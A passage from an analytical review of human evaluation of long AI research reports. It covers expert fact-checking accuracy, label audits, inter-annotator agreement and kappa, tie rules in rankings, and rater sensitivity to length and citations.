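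| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 30% | 86.0% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 30% | 90.9% |

The whole benchmark also includes 323 computer science claims that the researchers' own annotators labelled. Building it took more than 400 hours, or about 25 minutes per claim.

Every round used the same 143 hidden claims, and experts returned to the disputed ones. The final 90.9% therefore measures the accuracy of the labels after repeated revision, not how well the same experts would judge a new report, with or without a model's help.

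### How much of the gain came from the models?

The published breakdown of changes on the hidden claims matches the first audit. Converted from percentages to counts, it looks like this:

| Before the audit | Claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and model both right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert right, model wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Expert wrong, model right | 40 | 32 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |
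| Total | 143 | 115 |

The experts alone were right on 87 claims and the model alone on 104. Accepting every model verdict would have corrected a net 17 labels, and the experts' judgment about when to accept them added another 11. Roughly 60% of the first gain (17 of 28 labels) was available without any expert.

The experts' contribution is clearest on the 63 claims where they and the model disagreed. The experts were originally right on 23 of these. After seeing the model's evidence, they were right on 51 (81%), more than the 40 (63%) they would have got right by always deferring to the model.

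Of the 16 claims that both sides got wrong, none improved. Like expert adjudication, the procedure starts from disagreements, so it tends to miss shared errors, although a later model can reopen a claim.

The study had no group of experts who rechecked the disputed claims without a model's evidence, so some of the 32 corrections might have come from a second look or from the hint that something was in dispute. Each later audit also combined another look with a stronger model, so the gains from the two can't be separated. When models replaced the experts as auditors, the audited verdicts were again more accurate than those of the model under review. Comparing two arguments seems to help even when no human expert is involved in the comparison.

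DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own fact-checker, later scored 83.4% on the full test set with GPT-4.1. This score isn't comparable to the experts' 60.8%, which covers only the hidden claims. About 60% of the full set is supported, so calling every claim supported would score about 60% there, compared with 16% on the hidden claims. The researchers had also used DeepFact-Eval to help revise the labels they scored it against.

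### Length, difficulty or search effort?

The experts judged one sentence at a time, a part-by-part format that other researchers recommend for long texts. They still missed at least a quarter of the planted errors.

The audits suggest that the effort of finding evidence is a large part of the problem. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account by members of the research team, explains that an unaided expert has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor can compare "two concrete cases". In one example, a report said that 75% of participants in a 2024 trial preferred an injected HIV drug to daily pills. The expert rejected the claim after finding that the trial was still under way and that the cited press release didn't mention it. Reading the report more carefully would not have revealed either problem.

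Checking is much faster when raters already have the sources. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators checked 20 records of AI research sessions, each with about 286 claims and 155 actions, after reading the web pages the AI had used. They took 10 to 20 seconds per item, and their kappa was 0.83 before they discussed their answers. This suggests that raters can agree closely even on texts with hundreds of claims, but the study had no planted errors, so it doesn't show whether the annotators were right. In *LongEval*, raters had the source story and correctly judged 93% of altered and unaltered clauses.

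Some claims are also hard to judge however short the text. In a pilot for the study by Huang and colleagues, specialists in one branch of language-model research were slower and less accurate when checking reports on a neighbouring branch. The researchers also compared their fact-checker with older sets of human labels, including SciFact, which pairs single scientific claims with paper abstracts. The fact-checker's verdict differed from 29 of 188 SciFact labels, and the researchers concluded that the abstract didn't justify the human label in 12 of those cases.

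In another collection, ExpertQA, experts had labelled sentences from AI answers to their own questions. The fact-checker's verdicts differed from 90 of 200 labels. New experts re-examined 30 of the disputed sentences without knowing either verdict, and their judgments matched the fact-checker's on 28. Because they re-examined only disputed sentences, this result doesn't give the error rate for the whole collection, but it shows that experts' labels can be unreliable even when the experts don't have to read a long report.

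The evidence about length itself is informal. During the pilot, the researchers noticed that annotators concentrated well on the first several claims but did worse as the session and the report went on. They give no figures, and longer reports also had more claims to check, so fatigue from the number of decisions could explain the decline. To limit fatigue, the main study had annotators check a sample of claims, gave them an interface for finding each one in the report, and let them stop and resume. In the time-budget model, a checker who needs 25 minutes per claim instead of 30 seconds would run out of time after very few claims, even in a short report.

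A direct test would give one group of experts a 500-word extract and another the full report, with the same altered sentence in each and the same sources for both groups. If accuracy were lower with the full report, length would be the likely cause. Repeating the test without the sources would show how much having to search for them affects accuracy. An easier way to look for fatigue would be to compare experts' accuracy on the first and last claims they checked, provided that the order didn't depend on difficulty.

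In the pilot, second annotators who knew a subject slightly less well often deferred to the first annotator or settled on the same superficial judgment. Huang and colleagues say this can raise agreement without making the labels more correct.

### Doctors checking facts in health conclusions

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between experts in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*. AI systems answered medical questions with paragraph-long conclusions, and a language model split the text into single facts. Two doctors then used Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies, for two checks. For factual precision, they checked whether the review supported facts from the AI's conclusion. For factual recall, they checked whether the AI's conclusion covered facts from the review's conclusion.

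| | Factual precision | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Text to search | Full review | One AI-written conclusion |
| Possible labels | Supported, contradicted, not supported | Supported, not supported |
| Facts checked | 129 | 119 |
| Raw agreement | 69.1% | 83.2% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 36% | 51% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.66 |

(The chance figures are calculated from the published agreement and kappa.)

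The doctors agreed less when they had to search a full review, but this doesn't isolate the effect of length. That task also used three labels, so two doctors who both rejected a fact could still disagree about whether the review contradicted it or merely failed to support it. Correcting for chance doesn't remove this problem. Merging the contradicted and unsupported labels, as in the scoring of AI fact-checkers on the research reports, would show how much it mattered. Jung and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to both the longer text and the finer labels. The longer text was also the source, not the item being judged, which was a single fact in both tasks.

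Although the study had no planted errors, the disagreements put a ceiling on accuracy. If every fact has one right label, at least one doctor is wrong whenever the two disagree, so

average accuracy ≤ 1 − (share of disagreements / 2)

This gives upper limits of 85% for precision and 92% for recall. True accuracy could be much lower if the doctors made the same mistakes. They spent about six minutes on each fact and already had the relevant text, so these errors can't have come from having to search the literature or read a long AI report.

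Some of the disagreement was probably about what the labels meant. After the doctors discussed their first batch and the researchers refined the guidelines, agreement rose from 64% to 72% for precision and from 78% to 86% for recall on a second batch. A third doctor settled the remaining disagreements.

Because of the prevalence effect, raw agreement is a poor way to compare these doctors with other experts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether 908 comments in human and AI reviews of scientific papers were correct. They agreed on 85.8%, more than the doctors did on either task, but kappa was only 0.28.

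## Experts ranking whole research reports

Experts choosing between two AI research reports agree about as often as people did when comparing summaries of a few dozen words. We can't infer much about the effect of length from this, because agreement on reports depends heavily on the rules for ties and on how similar the reports are. These comparisons also have no right answers, so we can't use them to measure how often experts picked the better report.

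### Similar agreement on summaries and reports

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected experts' choices between reports to train a model that writes a scoring guide, or rubric, for each research question (*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*). Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of reports in Chinese and English. At least three experts judged each pair, and each expert had to pick a winner.

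Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the report pairs. The experts chose between two reports shown in random order, so chance agreement is about 50% and Fleiss' kappa is 0.428. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 75% and 67%. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to law being easier to verify and the arts more subjective, though the law reports may also have differed more in quality.

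Early work on training models with human feedback found similar rates on much shorter texts. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared summaries of Reddit posts. The human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with their hired raters 77% of the time. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported 73% agreement among the raters who produced the training data and 77% among a separate group.

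The reports were presumably many times longer than those summaries, but Lv and colleagues don't state their length. Under the guidelines, experts were to read both reports in full, reread them side by side, and spend 10 to 15 minutes on a pair. At 240 words a minute, an expert could read both reports twice in 15 minutes only if the reports averaged 900 words or less. If they were much longer, the experts must have skimmed or taken more than 15 minutes.

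These similar rates may mean that people judge long texts as reliably as short ones. Alternatively, experts may check less of a long report but respond to the same surface cues, which in the surface-cue model can keep agreement high while validity falls. The match could also be a coincidence, since the raters, rules and gaps in quality differed. The experts who compared reports had passed a test requiring 80% agreement with the researchers' labels, and the researchers reviewed batches with a kappa below 0.4. Both steps would tend to raise agreement, but the researchers also kept only the two best reports for each question, which would tend to lower it.

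The researchers also removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them, so the study can't show whether experts would have penalised such errors. Experts checking single claims in research reports were right only 60.8% of the time at first, so the report that wins a majority vote may not be the more accurate one.

### What 71.4% agreement can hide

Different kinds of judgment can produce the same agreement rate. Suppose every pair is equally hard, and each expert independently picks the better report 83% of the time. Two experts would then agree on 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of pairs. Suppose instead that experts always agree on 43% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. They would again agree on about 72% of pairs, because random choices match half the time.

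Lv and colleagues call 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, and say their rubric generator comes close at 65.7%. That bound holds if experts are equally likely to prefer either report in each disputed pair. If instead all pairs are equally hard, a model that always picked the report most experts would favour could match the three-person majority about 92% of the time. Both cases fit the published agreement figures, so the figures don't show how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes that better reading could correct.

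### Ties and similar systems

Agreement was much lower in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), where experts could rank reports as tied. The study used five experts, four of them with PhDs, and 200 computer science questions. For each question, two experts separately ranked three reports, drawn from six systems. This gave 600 pairwise comparisons, three per question, and the experts agreed on 55.0% of them.

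Comparisons in which one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner counted as disagreements. Hwang and colleagues say that giving these half credit raises agreement to 82.9%, but even half credit for all of the 45% of comparisons counted as disagreements would raise it to only 77.5%. They may have given full credit instead, which would mean that only one expert declared a tie in 27.9% of comparisons and the two picked opposite winners in 17.1%. Half credit would then raise agreement to 69%, close to the result of the forced choices.

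The experts also agreed more when the systems differed clearly in quality:

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% |
| The three best | 57.0% |
| All six | 55.0% |
| Three of clearly different quality | 64.1% |
| Two of clearly different quality | 73.1% |

Agreement varies by 18 points across the rows, even though the raters, the tie rule and the type of report are the same in each. That is more than the difference in agreement between the short summaries and the reports in the forced-choice study. The number of systems seems to matter less than their similarity, since agreement was about the same for the two best systems as for all six.

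The size of the effect is uncertain. If each system appeared equally often, the figures for two systems are each based on about 40 comparisons, with margins of error of around 15 points. The researchers also used the experts' rankings to decide which systems differed in quality. Two systems end up far apart in those rankings partly because the experts agreed about them, so choosing systems this way accounts for some of the increase.

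Agreement varies just as widely in other tests of research systems. Hwang and colleagues list published agreement rates of 68% for OpenScholar, 68.4% for DeepResearch Bench and 84% for ResearchQA. DeepResearchGym reported a kappa of 0.87 with seven systems, so agreement can be high even when many systems are compared. Researchers may still treat such ratings as a standard. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) cites the 68.4% figure for DeepResearch Bench and uses the average human score as its reference for testing LLM judges.

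Experts who spent longer on each report didn't necessarily agree more either. In the study that allowed ties, experts took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, at least twice as long per report as the guidelines in the forced-choice study suggested.

### Experts near a topic and experts on it

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether closer knowledge of a topic changes an expert's judgments. In one setting, experts chose existing questions in or near their field. In the other, they wrote their own about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. This part of the study measured how often the expert and an LLM judge preferred the same report. It can't show whether specialists agree more with one another, because only one expert judged each question.

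They did so in 65.0% of comparisons when the expert worked near the topic and 57.3% when the expert specialized in it. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the LLM judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. These figures come from 60 and 75 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. The questions also differed between the two settings, and the researchers had to replace one of the six systems in the specialist setting.

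A follow-up gives better evidence that expertise matters. Experts reviewed 151 passages on which they and the LLM judge had disagreed about relevance, and saw the judge's reasons where available. Both specialists and experts near the topic kept their own answer about 15% to 17% of the time. The experts near the topic more often switched to the judge's answer, while specialists more often called the difference subjective (p = 0.004). The test treated the passages as independent, though they came from only 20 reports, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

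As in the pilot by Huang and colleagues, such deference could raise agreement without improving accuracy.

The experts also scored each report's relevance, coverage and how well its citations supported its claims. They differed a lot in how closely their overall preferences followed their own scores. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another expert gave much more weight to relevance and to whether citations fully supported the claims.

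Two experts can agree on the strengths and weaknesses of two reports and still prefer different ones. For example, both may think that report A covers more of the question and report B has better citations. If one cares more about coverage and the other about citations, they will choose different reports, even if both have read every word. A researcher who collects only overall preferences can't tell this kind of disagreement from one caused by careless reading.

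### Agreement about a report's logic

Giving experts a shared set of criteria reduces this problem. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) asked three trained annotators which of two reports was more logical, allowing ties. They tested three sets of instructions on the same 200 pairs. One gave no criteria, and another defined eight qualities, such as sufficient evidence. The most detailed set added specific questions, good and bad examples, and directions to relevant passages, which a language model wrote after seeing both reports.

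| | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 70.1% | 0.37 | 53% |
| General criteria | 78.7% | 0.67 | 36% |
| Criteria written for each pair | 81.7% | 0.71 | 37% |

(The last column is calculated from the other two.)

Kappa nearly doubled, but raw agreement rose by only 12 points. Part of the gain in kappa came from a fall in chance agreement, because the annotators spread their verdicts more evenly across the three options when they had criteria. If chance agreement had stayed at 53%, kappa would have risen to 0.55 and then 0.61.

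Most of the improvement came from the general criteria. Criteria written for each pair added a small further gain, but it is harder to interpret. The language model directed all three annotators to the same passages, so they may have overlooked the same flaws.

The experts agreed least on whether a report contradicted itself. Even with the most detailed criteria, kappa was 0.42, compared with 0.78 for whether the evidence was sufficient. Contradictions may be particularly hard to find in long texts because a reader has to remember a figure from one section when reading another, although kappa was 0.72 for how well the sections fitted together, which also requires reading the whole report. If few reports contained obvious contradictions, the prevalence effect could also explain the low value.

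### Do raters follow length and citations?

The largest study of ratings and surface cues in answers with citations concerns ordinary users. In Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, people asked their own questions, saw answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search, and voted for one. The researchers analysed about 12,000 votes with a statistical model of the form

log-odds that A wins = difference in the systems' strength + β × difference in the feature

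A positive coefficient (β) means people tended to prefer answers with more of the feature. β was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, an answer one unit longer on the researchers' normalised scale would win 58% of the time, and an answer one unit higher in citations would win 55% of the time. The effect of length was less than half as large for simple factual questions.

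The researchers then used language models to check whether the cited web pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supported claims and 0.27 for the number of claims with an irrelevant citation, so users seemed to reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Claims that the cited page contradicted had no significant effect.

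This suggests that irrelevant citations may win votes, but doesn't prove it. Longer answers tend to have more claims of every kind, so both coefficients may partly reflect length or content. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were on a related subject or differed only subtly from the claim, so a user could easily miss the mismatch. The answers were also much shorter than research reports, averaging 168 words for factual questions and 393 for analysis.

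Researchers rating scientific answers responded differently. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed two datasets in which the raters could consult the cited sources. SciArena contributed 12,249 comparisons from 102 researchers, and ResearchQA contributed 169 from a pool of 31 PhD-level annotators. The analysis separated the number of citations from their variety, which it measured as

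variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. Ten citations to one paper score 0, while ten citations to ten papers score 3.3.

The table shows how a difference of one standard deviation in each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
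| More citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.05) |
| More varied sources | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |

Raters in both datasets preferred varied sources but not a larger number of citations. This doesn't necessarily conflict with ordinary users' votes, because an answer that cites more sources usually has more citations and more variety, and only the analysis of the scientific answers separated the two. When variety is held constant, an answer with more citations is mostly citing the same sources again.

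The results for length conflict, and SciArena is the more trustworthy of the two datasets. It is over 70 times as large as ResearchQA and includes 23 models, and the analysis adjusted for each model's general quality. Every comparison in ResearchQA was between the same two models, and the analysis made no such adjustment. If one model's answers were both longer and better, the analysis would attribute some of the difference in quality to length. Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in the annotators, the procedures and the responses compared may explain the conflict.

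The ResearchQA raters also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. A one-standard-deviation difference in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10 points, so these raters seem to have done more than count citations.

Smaller studies also show people choosing the shorter text. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes two systems in a competition for AI answers that cite sources. In one batch of 17 topics, assessors strongly preferred the system that averaged 805 words and 17 references over the one that averaged 951 words and 29. The preferred answers were easier to read on every topic but covered fewer of the required points. In another batch, assessors favored the other system, though not significantly, so the two batches together don't establish a preference for either.

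*JudgmentBench* (2026) had models write outputs of deliberately different quality. Always choosing the longer output would have picked the better one 99.3% of the time. People picked the better one 66.9% of the time, so they can't have been following length alone. The original comparisons can't show how much length influenced them, because length and quality were almost perfectly linked.

The experts in the 5,651-pair study were explicitly warned that length, rich formatting and the number of citations shouldn't decide their choice. The researchers don't say how often the longer or more heavily cited report won, so it isn't clear whether the warnings worked.

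There is even less evidence about formatting. Hwang and colleagues gave every report the same format so that formatting wouldn't influence the experts. The experts ranked reports from one system, Elicit, fifth out of six, while the LLM judge ranked them second. The researchers suggest that reformatting may have hurt Elicit's reports, but they didn't show experts the original versions for comparison. ReportLogic tested changes to length and structure that left a report's logic intact, and found that longer text misled the judges most, but those judges were all language models.
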